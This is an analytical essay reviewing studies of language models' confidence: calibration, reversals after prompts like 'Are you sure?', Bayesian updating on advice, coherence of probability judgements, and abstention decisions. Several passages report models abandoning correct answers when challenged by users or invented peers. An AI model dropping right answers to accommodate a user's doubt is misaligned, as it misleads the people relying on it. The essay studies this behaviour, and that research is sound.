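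It is harder to say how overconfident the larger commercial models are. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and, after each answer, asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 100. They added the rating to the model's total if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, which they take to mean that it was more confident when it was right. But it got 169 questions right, so it would have scored 13,800 by saying 100 every time. Its confidence ratings may have been higher for right answers than for wrong ones, or they may nearly all have been 100.

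The total also misleads in the other direction. Llama 4 Scout got 73 questions right and scored −1,785, which Saadat and Nemzer interpret as systematic overconfidence. A model with the same answers that stated its true accuracy of 36.5% every time would have scored even lower, at −1,971.

GPT-5.2's total of 8,543 is more informative. With 133 right answers and 67 wrong ones, it could reach that total only if its average confidence was at most 71 on the wrong answers and at least 29 points higher on the right ones. So it did discriminate between right and wrong answers. But its accuracy was 66.5%, and its overall average confidence could have been anything from 43 to 90, so we can't tell from the total whether it was overconfident.

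### When a challenge is evidence

Pawitan and Holmes's argument also assumes that a model with a coherent sense of confidence would be equally likely to keep its answer however it was asked to reconsider. They note that "think again" may suggest that the user wants a different answer. If people say it more often after wrong answers than after right ones, the phrase is evidence of a mistake, and a coherent respondent should become less confident on hearing it.

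Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Write $R$ and $W$ for the answer being right or wrong, and $C$ for the challenge:

$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(W \mid C)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C \mid W)}$$

At a confidence of 0.9, the odds that the answer is right are 9 to 1. If a challenge is three times as likely after a wrong answer, the odds fall to 3 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.75. On a two-option question the other answer then has a probability of only 0.25, so there is no reason to switch. Switching makes sense only if the challenge is so much likelier after a wrong answer that it outweighs the original odds:

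| Confidence before the challenge | How many times likelier a challenge must be after a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.66 | More than 1.9 |
| 0.90 | More than 9 |
| 0.995 | More than 199 |
| 1 | No number is enough |

On the formal fallacies, GPT-4 Turbo's median token probability was above 0.995. After the prompt "Please think again carefully", it changed 83% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, or 88% of all its answers. At least 38% of its answers must therefore have had a token probability above 0.995 and changed anyway. Changing those answers would be sensible only if a challenge were very strong evidence that the answer was wrong. If users challenged 60% of wrong answers, for example, they could challenge no more than about one in 330 right answers.

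This reasoning assumes that token probability is the model's credence. If it isn't, GPT-4 Turbo may have been much less sure than 0.995. Suppose its credence in a typical answer was 0.66, the same as its accuracy. A challenge would then justify a switch if users were just twice as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one, which is a reasonable thing to believe about them. The reversals would make sense, and the token probabilities and the stated scores of 100 would both greatly exaggerate the model's credence.

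The scores and the reversals can't both accurately reflect a single credence. A model that is 100% confident should never switch answers, and even if it had rounded up from 99.5, it would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 199 to switch. It's unclear whether the model updated badly or reported its confidence badly.

The researchers challenged every answer in this experiment, so the belief that a challenge signals an error would have been false. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its handler. A teacher who challenged only GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers would see it fix 98% of them and might think it excellent at finding its own mistakes.

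GPT-4 Turbo's response to another of their prompts is harder to excuse. In the post-confidence prompt, the model was asked to score its confidence and then to check its answer, with the words "We always ask our LLM to double-check their answers". If this is true, the request is no evidence that the answer is wrong. GPT-4 Turbo still changed 35% of its causal judgements, including 28% of those it had just scored at 95 or more. A second look can uncover real mistakes, but here accuracy fell from 71% to 65%.

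Different versions of a model also behaved very differently. On the formal fallacies, the original GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers and GPT-4o only 18%. Mistral AI's models showed the opposite pattern: the older Mistral Large tended to keep its answers, while Mistral Large 2 tended to change them. Accuracy was similar across versions, so differences in knowledge probably don't explain this. Pawitan and Holmes speculate that larger models change their answers more. Another possibility is that each version learned a different way of responding to doubt, in which case persistence partly measures that habit rather than confidence.

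### Advice of known accuracy

A fair test of updating needs evidence of known strength, and nobody can say exactly how strong "think again" is as evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, provided such evidence by telling models how accurate an adviser was. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. The researchers then showed it an answer supposedly from another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser didn't exist, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

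They measured confidence by token probability, recalibrated with a temperature of 3.3, which left an expected calibration error of 0.09. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each piece of advice should have changed that confidence. For example, if Gemma was 90% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, its confidence should have fallen to 79%.

With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. Agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is nearly right. The overreaction also affected its choices. On a two-option question, a Bayesian gives in to a disagreeing adviser only when less confident than the adviser is accurate. Gemma gave in at much higher levels of confidence:

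| Accuracy of the disagreeing adviser | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so Gemma should have ignored its advice. Some of the switches in that row would have happened without advice, because Gemma drew a new answer at random each time, but its failure to ignore the adviser is still striking.

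The lopsided reaction also breaks a law of probability, which says that a model's confidence after hearing the adviser should, on average, equal its confidence before. If the model starts at 90%, an adviser with 70% accuracy has a 66% chance of agreeing, which should raise confidence to 95.5%, and a 34% chance of disagreeing, which should lower it to 79.4%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 90%. If the two changes are 1.095 and 2.58 times as large as they should be, the average is only about 85%, so the model is either too confident before the advice or not confident enough afterwards. This assumes that Gemma accepted the adviser's stated accuracy.

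Gemma made the opposite error when it could see its first answer. With no advice, its confidence was 0.21 too high on average when the answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden. Seeing the answer should make little difference, because the same model can work out its probabilities from the question again. The two errors partly cancel in ordinary conversation, where the first answer stays visible. Opposing advice changed 85% of Gemma's answers when they were hidden and 39% when they were visible. After opposing advice, its confidence was only slightly too high when the answer was visible.

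Gemma wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. In an easy test of whether numbers were even, it rejected a wrong first answer displayed by the researchers 74.5% of the time. When they displayed its own answer, which was always right, it changed that answer 8.8% of the time.

GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck with visible answers, but the researchers couldn't test how it updated because they couldn't access its token probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

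Despite its errors, Gemma changed its answers in an orderly way, more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when its own initial confidence was higher. We would have no obvious reason to expect this pattern from a model that merely produced whatever text suits a challenge. The results suggest that confidence helps determine whether a model changes its answer, and that the model gives the wrong weight to the advice it receives.

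### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

Saadat and Nemzer, who work at the technology company TELUS Digital, also challenged their four models in two ways. They followed the same first answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", in separate conversations. The table gives the number of right answers out of 200:

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
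|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned nine of its right answers after the question and 93 after the denial. It gave in too often, but the order makes sense, since a flat denial is normally stronger evidence of a mistake than a question. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers after the question but only 30 after the denial. That would make sense only if users who ask whether it is sure were better informed than users who tell it that it is wrong. This is possible, since a teacher might ask rather than tell, but it seems more likely that the two phrases trigger different learned responses.

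GPT-5.2's new answers were also poor. After "Are you sure?" it replaced at least 78 answers, and only six of the replacements were right. Doubting an answer to an open-ended question isn't enough reason to change it, because the new answer has to be more likely to be right than the old one. However, the study used only 200 questions and one phrase of each kind, so it can't show how general the pattern is.

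Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested a challenge from several sources at once. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then showed it an invented discussion in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

They conclude that sampling agreement gives a superficial picture of what a model believes. That seems a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't show that the model was incoherent, because disagreement from several independent peers can be strong evidence. On a two-option question, six independent peers who are each right 70% of the time and all disagree with an answer held with 99% confidence would justify abandoning it, but three would not. A coherent model should also account for the possibility that the agents were not independent.

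The fall to 33.8% comes from a pilot study, and the main tests found smaller effects. Xu and colleagues wrote about eight related questions for each fact and checked whether the model answered them correctly. When all the peers gave wrong answers, the Qwen3 model's accuracy was 81% on the facts whose related questions it had answered best and 62% on those whose related questions it had answered worst. Adding a single peer who gave the right answer raised accuracy considerably in both groups.

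In every sample, one model answered that a railway in Waldo County, Maine, began in Belfast, but on a related question it answered that Belfast is not in Waldo County. After reading a misleading text, it changed the starting point to Burnham Junction. Well-supported facts were more resilient, but they also tended to be better known and easier, so familiarity may explain part of their resilience.

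Asking a model to reconsider usually helped in these tests. When peers had given the Qwen3 model misleading answers about the less well-supported facts, asking it to reconsider raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 83.5%. Such a prompt may therefore help a model recover from someone else's error, but do harm when the prompt is the only reason for doubt.

### Why the link to token probability looks weak

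Sampling agreement was at its maximum for all 995 questions in the pilot, so it couldn't predict which answers would survive. Similarly, stated confidence couldn't correlate with token probability for the GPT models on the formal fallacies, because every score was 100.

A correlation also shrinks when most of the scores are at the ceiling. Suppose an internal quantity with a bell-shaped distribution completely determines whether a model says 100 or 95, with a share $p$ of its answers getting 95. The correlation between the quantity and the score is then

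$$r = \frac{\varphi(z_p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $z_p$ is the cut-off between the two scores in standard deviations and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve there. If half the scores are 100, the correlation is 0.80. If 79% are 100, as for Mistral Large 2 on the formal fallacies, it is 0.71, and if 98% are, it is only 0.35. The score is a perfectly faithful report in all three cases, but a very coarse one.

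Token probabilities also cluster near 1, where small differences in probability can mean large differences in odds. On causal judgement, Pawitan and Holmes compared the median token probability of answers with stated scores of 95 or more with that of the rest. For GPT-4o, the medians were 0.9770 and 0.9999, or odds of about 42 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. As printed, the higher-scored answers have the lower median, so the link would be negative unless the figures are in the wrong order. Token probability clearly rose with persistence and accuracy, so its weak link is specific to the stated scores.

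Written reasoning makes the bunching worse. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer general-knowledge questions either directly or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the token probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Even on questions where both methods led to the same option, calibration worsened for all seven. Once a model has written an argument for option C, "C" is the highly likely next token whether or not the argument is good.

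Older results suggest that the link between models' stated certainty and their token probabilities has been growing stronger. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their certainty on a six-point scale and measured the rank correlation between the ratings and the token probabilities. It averaged 0.42 for GPT-4, about 0.16 for an earlier instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, and roughly zero for GPT-3 itself. A correlation of 0.42 between a six-point scale and a finely graded probability is far from negligible, and it would be hard to explain if current models had no common source for the two measures.

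How researchers measure token probability can change which signal looks better. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. When that text was just the question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. It rose to 0.757 when they used the prompt that had produced the answer. Which signal was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The instruction in the prompt accounted for most of the shift.

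The shift was much smaller when the models chose from listed options, and the same signal was always better. The answers in Pawitan and Holmes's study were single keywords such as "valid", so this problem probably affects their comparison less than studies with free-text answers.

Calibration figures for token probability also depend on how that probability is defined. It can be the raw probability of the chosen label or that label's share of the probability given to all valid labels. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that this choice changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. For one model on one prompt, the error was 0.891 under one definition, which is very poor, and 0.066 under the other, which is quite good.

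Kim and Kang also found that models' stated confidence was unstable across two accepted forms of the same correct answer, averaging 0.114 higher for the standard form. Unlike "think again", a different name for the same answer doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong, although a model might state lower confidence because a marker could reject the less common form.

### Which kinds of coherence suffer

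| Observation | Kind of coherence it damages |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | None |
| Reversals after "Please think again carefully" | Agreement between measures; prompt stability only if the request is no evidence of error |
| Reversals after a supposedly routine request; higher confidence when the first answer is visible; different confidence for two forms of one answer | Prompt stability |
| Overreaction to opposing advice | Probabilistic coherence, if the model accepts the adviser's stated accuracy |
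| Weak links between stated scores and token probability | Agreement between measures, though ceilings and measurement choices exaggerate the damage |

The evidence against prompt stability is stronger than the original "think again" result suggests, but it now comes from different experiments. The evidence against probabilistic coherence is only indirect, and comes from how confidence changes in response to advice. None of these observations tests action consistency, because the models had nothing to gain or lose by keeping an answer.

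## Do the confidences fit any single probability function?

Gemma 3 12B's overreaction to advice was incoherent only if the model believed what it had read about the adviser. A more direct test of coherence is to ask a model several logically related questions and check whether its confidences fit a single probability function.

### Four rules for related confidences

Take the question "In which city was the director of Fight Club born?" Answering it takes two steps: David Fincher directed the film, and Fincher was born in Denver. If $c$ stands for confidence, a coherent model should follow four rules:

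- Confidences in rival answers add up to 1, or $\sum_j c(y_j) = 1$. A model passes with 0.7 for Denver, 0.2 for Knoxville and 0.1 for everywhere else.
- A two-step question obeys the product rule, $c(\text{both steps}) = c(\text{director}) \times c(\text{birthplace, given the director})$. With 0.9 for Fincher and 0.8 for Denver given Fincher, the full question should get 0.72.
- A question is never likelier to be answered correctly than one its answer entails, so $c(\text{both steps}) \le c(\text{birthplace, given the director})$. A model that is 85% sure of its answer to the full question and only 80% sure once it has been told about Fincher breaks this rule.
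- Paraphrases get equal confidence, $c(x, y) = c(x', y)$. Asking for the director's "birthplace" instead should change nothing.

Matta and colleagues applied these rules to stated confidence, P(True) and sampling agreement. Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, which they tested on about 1,500 questions per rule. For sampling agreement, they sampled 16 replies to each question at temperature 0.5.

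| Test | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the rivals' total from 1 | 5.055 | 0 by construction |
| Average departure from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Questions that broke the entailment rule | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average change between paraphrases | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.825 |

Stated confidence failed the test of rival answers badly. The model often gave several different answers to one question over its 16 replies. When asked about each answer in a separate conversation, it was nearly certain every time, and the confidences added up to about 600% on average. P(True) did almost as badly, totaling about 500%.

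Stated confidence seemed to follow the other rules only because it stayed near 100%. If a model gives 1.0 to both steps and 1.0 to the full question, the product rule holds whether or not its answers are right. Sampling agreement used the whole scale and was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its violations are more informative. But they need a closer look, because a coherent model can also produce them in several ways.

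### How much of the 31% could be noise

An estimate from 16 samples is rough. If a model would give an answer half the time in an unlimited number of replies, the standard error of its share in 16 replies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{16}} = 0.125$$

The entailment test compares two such estimates, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.18. The table shows how often chance alone would give the full question a higher estimate than the easier one when the model's true shares satisfy the rule.

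| True share, full question | True share, easier question | Chance of an apparent violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 32% |

A model that never broke the rule could therefore show a violation rate of 31% from noise alone, if knowing the director rarely made it much surer of the birthplace. If the extra information usually helped a lot, noise would explain only a small part of the figure. We can't tell from the rate which is the case, but we could from the size of the reversals. Matta and colleagues call the drops in confidence substantial, but the violation rate counts a difference of one reply in 16 the same as a difference of ten.

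To check for noise, they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16 in six models, and the average spread between paraphrases grew from 0.438 to 0.508. They argue that noise would have shrunk with more samples, so the violations must come from the model. That argument is reasonable for paraphrases, but they did not repeat the comparison for entailment or work out how many reversals noise would produce.

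They tested nine more models on smaller samples and reported entailment results for five. The violation rates range from 14% for a small Llama model to 40% for a larger one. Judging from the standard errors, each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions, so the differences between models are unreliable.

The departures from the product rule are harder to explain by noise alone. With 16 samples, noise would make a coherent model depart from the rule by at most about 0.14 on average, but the observed average was 0.257.

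### Coherent models that would fail

Both two-step tests supply the correct answer to the first step. This creates a problem when the model has that step wrong. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Quentin Tarantino directed Fight Club and certain that he was born in Knoxville. It will answer "Knoxville" to the full question with a confidence of about 0.95. Told that the director was Fincher, it might give Denver only 0.5. It has broken the entailment rule without being incoherent, because its confidence in the full answer should be an average over the possible directors:

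$$P(\text{Knoxville}) = \sum_d P(d \text{ directed})\,P(\text{Knoxville} \mid d \text{ directed})$$

Probability theory doesn't require this average to be smaller than the confidence in Denver given Fincher. Matta and colleagues say that the entailment holds by the construction of the dataset. It holds in the actual world, but a coherent model has to obey it only if it holds in every world to which the model gives a nonzero probability.

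This model fails the product test by even more. It gives Fincher 0.05 and Denver 0.5, so the product is 0.025, while its confidence in the full answer is 0.95. If it made a mistake like this on a quarter of the questions, these mistakes alone would add about 0.23 to the average departure. A fairer test would supply the model's own answer to the first step, or leave out questions where that answer was wrong.

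Changing the temperature can also make a model violate the product rule. For example, a model's shares at a temperature of 1 might be 0.80 and 0.75 for the two steps and 0.60 for the full question, which satisfies the rule. If each answer is a single token with one rival, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these shares to 0.94, 0.90 and 0.69. The product of the two steps is now 0.85, about 0.15 higher than the share for the full question, solely because the temperature changed.

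### Incoherent beliefs or a bad measure

The test relies on two hypotheses, that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the measure captures them accurately. Matta and colleagues note that, in principle, a violation shows only that at least one of these is false, not which one.

The researchers propose using paraphrases to test whether the incoherence lies in the model's beliefs. If a measure is stable across paraphrases but still breaks the other rules, they attribute the incoherence to the beliefs. Sampling agreement changed by 0.163 on average between paraphrases, so by this standard the 31% isn't evidence of incoherent beliefs, although they describe it as a failure of the model. The 0.163 is also hard to interpret, because agreement can differ by up to 0.14 on average between two sets of 16 replies to an identically worded question, and the researchers themselves attribute the change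 to separate sampling.

The evidence of instability is stronger in the smaller tests, which used about six wordings for each of 35 facts. In six of the nine models, the average gap between the highest and lowest sampling agreement was about 0.5 or more, while noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.32 at most.

A user who needs probabilities may not care whether the model's beliefs are incoherent or the measure fails to reflect them, since the resulting numbers can't be treated as probabilities in either case. But the distinction is crucial to whether models have a coherent sense of confidence, because an unfaithful measure could produce incoherent numbers even if the underlying beliefs were coherent.

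Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, show that the size and direction of the error depend on how confidence is measured. They gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels, and asked of each label both whether it applied and whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but on average the token probabilities came to 0.264 too little and the stated probabilities to 0.054 too much. For 196 of the 480 pairs of questions, the token probabilities favoured "no" to both. A single set of beliefs can't err in opposite directions, so at least one of the measures doesn't accurately reflect the model's beliefs.

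The same study also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and asked it every question twice to account for noise. From the differences between the repeats, Li and colleagues calculated that an equally noisy but coherent system would miss the rule by 0.013. Jev missed it by 0.064, about five times as much. Matta and colleagues could have checked the 31% for noise in the same way if they had drawn a second set of 16 replies to each question.

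### Newer models and whole sets of forecasts

Checking one rule at a time can miss conflicts that only show up among many answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore tested whole sets. They showed models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. There were 14 such events, and the model saw each in a separate session. The researchers then calculated how far the forecasts $p_i$ were from the nearest coherent set:

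$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_i\,\lvert \pi(E_i) - p_i \rvert$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all probability functions and $E_i$ is the event that forecast $i$ concerns. The result is the largest change any one forecast needs, and it equals the profit that someone betting against the forecasts could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The separate forecasts add up to 0.0334 less than the combined one, and splitting the correction equally among the three forecasts changes each by 0.0111.

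The test covered fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average correction needed to make a model's forecasts coherent ranged from about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to nearly 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. So coherence is a matter of degree, and some models are nearly coherent on simple questions. The more coherent models also tended to forecast better, though the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

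In all five repeats, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical, so noise was not the main reason for its small incoherence. The contents of the prompt mattered more. The incoherence almost vanished when the model saw all 14 events in one prompt. It increased when a user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and the worst remarks, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, raised it by up to ten times. A plausible explanation is that the model shifts every forecast towards the number mentioned. If it shifts its forecasts for an event and its complement towards 70%, their total rises above 100%.

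The result with all 14 events in view is encouraging for users, but less so as evidence of stored beliefs. A model that sees every question can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up, even if it has no settled opinion about any of the events. Its answers across separate sessions can be coherent only if whatever produces them is already consistent.

### Incoherence that looks human

People also break the laws of probability, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked whether models break them in the same way. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models judge 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be cold or rainy. They asked for each probability separately and combined the answers in ways that should always give zero. Two of these identities are

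$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

When people's answers are put into the top identity, which adds two terms and subtracts two, the total averages close to zero. The total is too high for the other identity, which adds one more term than it subtracts, and about twice as high for identities that add two more than they subtract. All four models showed this pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

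One explanation, the Bayesian sampler, assumes that the underlying beliefs are coherent. To judge how likely rain is, a person mentally draws a few examples of days and counts the rainy ones. Since a handful of examples is weak evidence, the person corrects the count towards the middle of the scale. With $N$ examples and a correction of strength $\beta$, the average judgement of an event with underlying probability $\theta$ is

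$$E[\hat{p}] = \frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, underlying probabilities of 0.3 for $A$, 0.2 for $B$ without $A$, and 0.5 for $A$ or $B$ give average judgements of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The underlying probabilities are coherent, because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, but the first two judgements sum to 0.60, which is 0.10 more than the third. When an identity is written as a sum of terms equal to zero, each plus sign in excess of the number of minus signs adds 0.10 to the error. This bias comes from the correction for having so few samples, since sampling noise alone would average out over many judgements.

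If this is how models work, they could have coherent beliefs even though their reports are incoherent. But the evidence for it is weak. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish the sampler from a rival theory in which people count correctly but misread some of the examples. They prefer the sampler because of theoretical work that treats next-word prediction as Bayesian inference. A respondent who said 50% to everything would also produce deviations that grow with the surplus of plus signs, so the pattern mainly shows that the judgements are pulled towards 50%.

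The researchers also found that repeated judgements of one event vary most when their average is near 0.5. The sampler predicts this, but so would many other accounts, because answers that average close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary.

The sampler also predicts that confidences in a claim and its denial should total exactly 1 on average, because the corrections cancel, while those for three exclusive labels should total more than 1. In later data, Jev roughly fits this prediction, with totals of 1.05 and 1.14. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities total only 0.74 and 0.71, which the sampler doesn't explain.

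### Predictions about data in the prompt

Coherence also constrains how a model learns from examples in its prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the martingale property to test whether models satisfy this constraint.

Imagine a drug trial in which the order of the patients carries no information. After seeing the results of $n$ patients, a Bayesian gives the next patient and any later one the same chance of recovery:

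$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

Suppose that after seeing 50 patients, a model gives the next one a 60% chance of recovery. If a recovery would raise its next prediction to 64% and a failure would lower it to 54%, its current prediction for patient 52 is 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 54% = 60%, the same as for patient 51, as it should be. But if a failure would leave the prediction at 60%, the prediction for patient 52 is 62.4%. The model then gives patient 52 a better chance than patient 51, although it has no information that distinguishes them. If such a model generates outcomes for missing patients, its forecast changes on average even though it has received no new data.

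Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4 on artificial data. With 50 yes-or-no observations in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures became more common when the models generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on made-up patient records written in words.

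The failures over long runs are less serious than they look, because even a small chance of error adds up. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each observation will do so at least once in 22% of 25-observation runs and 63% of 100-observation runs. The researchers point this out and mostly rely on short runs for that reason. They suspect that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant partly causes the failures, since the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

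In one sense, a language model's token probabilities always fit a single probability function. At a temperature of 1, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives every possible text a probability, and these add up to 1. But in these tests that function didn't treat the patients as interchangeable, so the models were incoherent about the trial that the text described.

### What human failures imply

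People often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, and their probabilities for three or more mutually exclusive possibilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Both habits break the laws of probability. If we still credit people with a sense of confidence, we can't conclude that a model lacks one just because it breaks the same laws.

A bias that models share with people is only weak evidence that they share beliefs, though. The models learned from text that people wrote, including people's probability estimates, so they could reproduce human errors without the mental process that causes them.

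The size and kind of a model's deviations are more informative. Rating six rival answers as nearly certain goes well beyond the usual human excess. People's judgements of a hypothesis and its complement tend to add up to about 1, so favouring "no" to both a statement and its denial in 41% of pairs differs from the usual human pattern. By contrast, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5 almost perfectly followed the rule that such pairs add up to 1, according to Li and colleagues.

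The conditions also differ. A person who has just said that Fincher almost certainly directed Fight Club will remember it when asked about Tarantino a minute later, whereas a model that gets each question in a new session has no access to its earlier answers. The closest human equivalent may be asking the same person on different days, after they have forgotten what they said.

### Training models to be coherent

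Coherence is attractive as a training target because measuring it needs no answer key. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, another version of the same study, Matta, Naphade and Zou tried a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation. It uses four templates of related questions and penalises a model when someone could guarantee a profit by combining bets at its stated probabilities. They compared it with training on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's confidence in an answer and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong.

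The new method produced more coherent confidences than Brier training, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. The first result is unsurprising because the method trains on almost the same thing the test measures. The second is more interesting because it suggests that the model learned something more general than the templates. But the comparison measured only coherence, so it doesn't show whether the confidences became more accurate.

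There is some reason to hope that a model's confidences fit a single probability function, because for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the truth turns out to be. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.60 to its denial. Replacing these with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the claim is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is false. But this theorem shows only that a better coherent set exists, and training might lead the model to a different set.

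Andrews proposes the betting test as a training signal in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) but insists on keeping other signals too, because coherent confidences can still be badly wrong. Li and colleagues give an extreme example from their three-label test. A model could satisfy every rule they checked without reading the item if it always answered 1/3 when asked whether a label applied and 2/3 when asked whether it didn't.

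## Do models act on their own confidence?

A model that gives coherent confidences but ignores them when making decisions lacks action consistency. Three teams have tested whether models act on their confidence, and their results seem to conflict. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues concluded that confidence helps control whether a model answers or abstains. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models hardly ever abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found that models often bet against their own forecasts.

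### Confidence measured before the choice

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In Phase 1, the researchers recorded the model's stated confidence and the recalibrated token probability of the option it chose. The model had to pick an option in this phase, so the prospect of abstaining could not affect either measure.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and did so less often when its token probability in Phase 1 had been high. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The probability's standardised effect was 0.99, roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how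 closely Wikipedia text matched it.

The researchers estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. However, their published coefficients for the statistical model with confidence as its only predictor give 56%, so the exact cut-off is uncertain.

Abstaining also improved GPT-4o's accuracy less than one might expect. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer. When it could abstain, it gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right.

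Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. These models abstained on 27%, 82% and 44% of the questions, respectively. The researchers also tested a Llama model but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4%. Their conclusion therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often under this prompt.

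In all four models, stated confidence and token probability together predicted abstention better than either did alone. But stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Kumaran later examined this mismatch in a study of readiness to commit to an answer.

### Steering the decision

Phase 3 tested whether changing an internal signal would change the decision. Kumaran and colleagues looked for a steering pattern in Gemma using questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it had the option to abstain. For each question, they subtracted the token probability of abstaining from that of the best answer. The pattern was the difference in average activations between 25 questions where this margin was large and 25 where it was small.

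On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. Strong steering raised this to 66.5% when it was towards low confidence and cut it to 7.0% when it was towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% with low-confidence steering and 53.7% with high-confidence steering, which makes sense if the extra answers were more doubtful.

This is strong evidence that the pattern influences abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in an answer. The margin used to define the pattern included the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The pattern may therefore partly represent a tendency to pick the fifth option.

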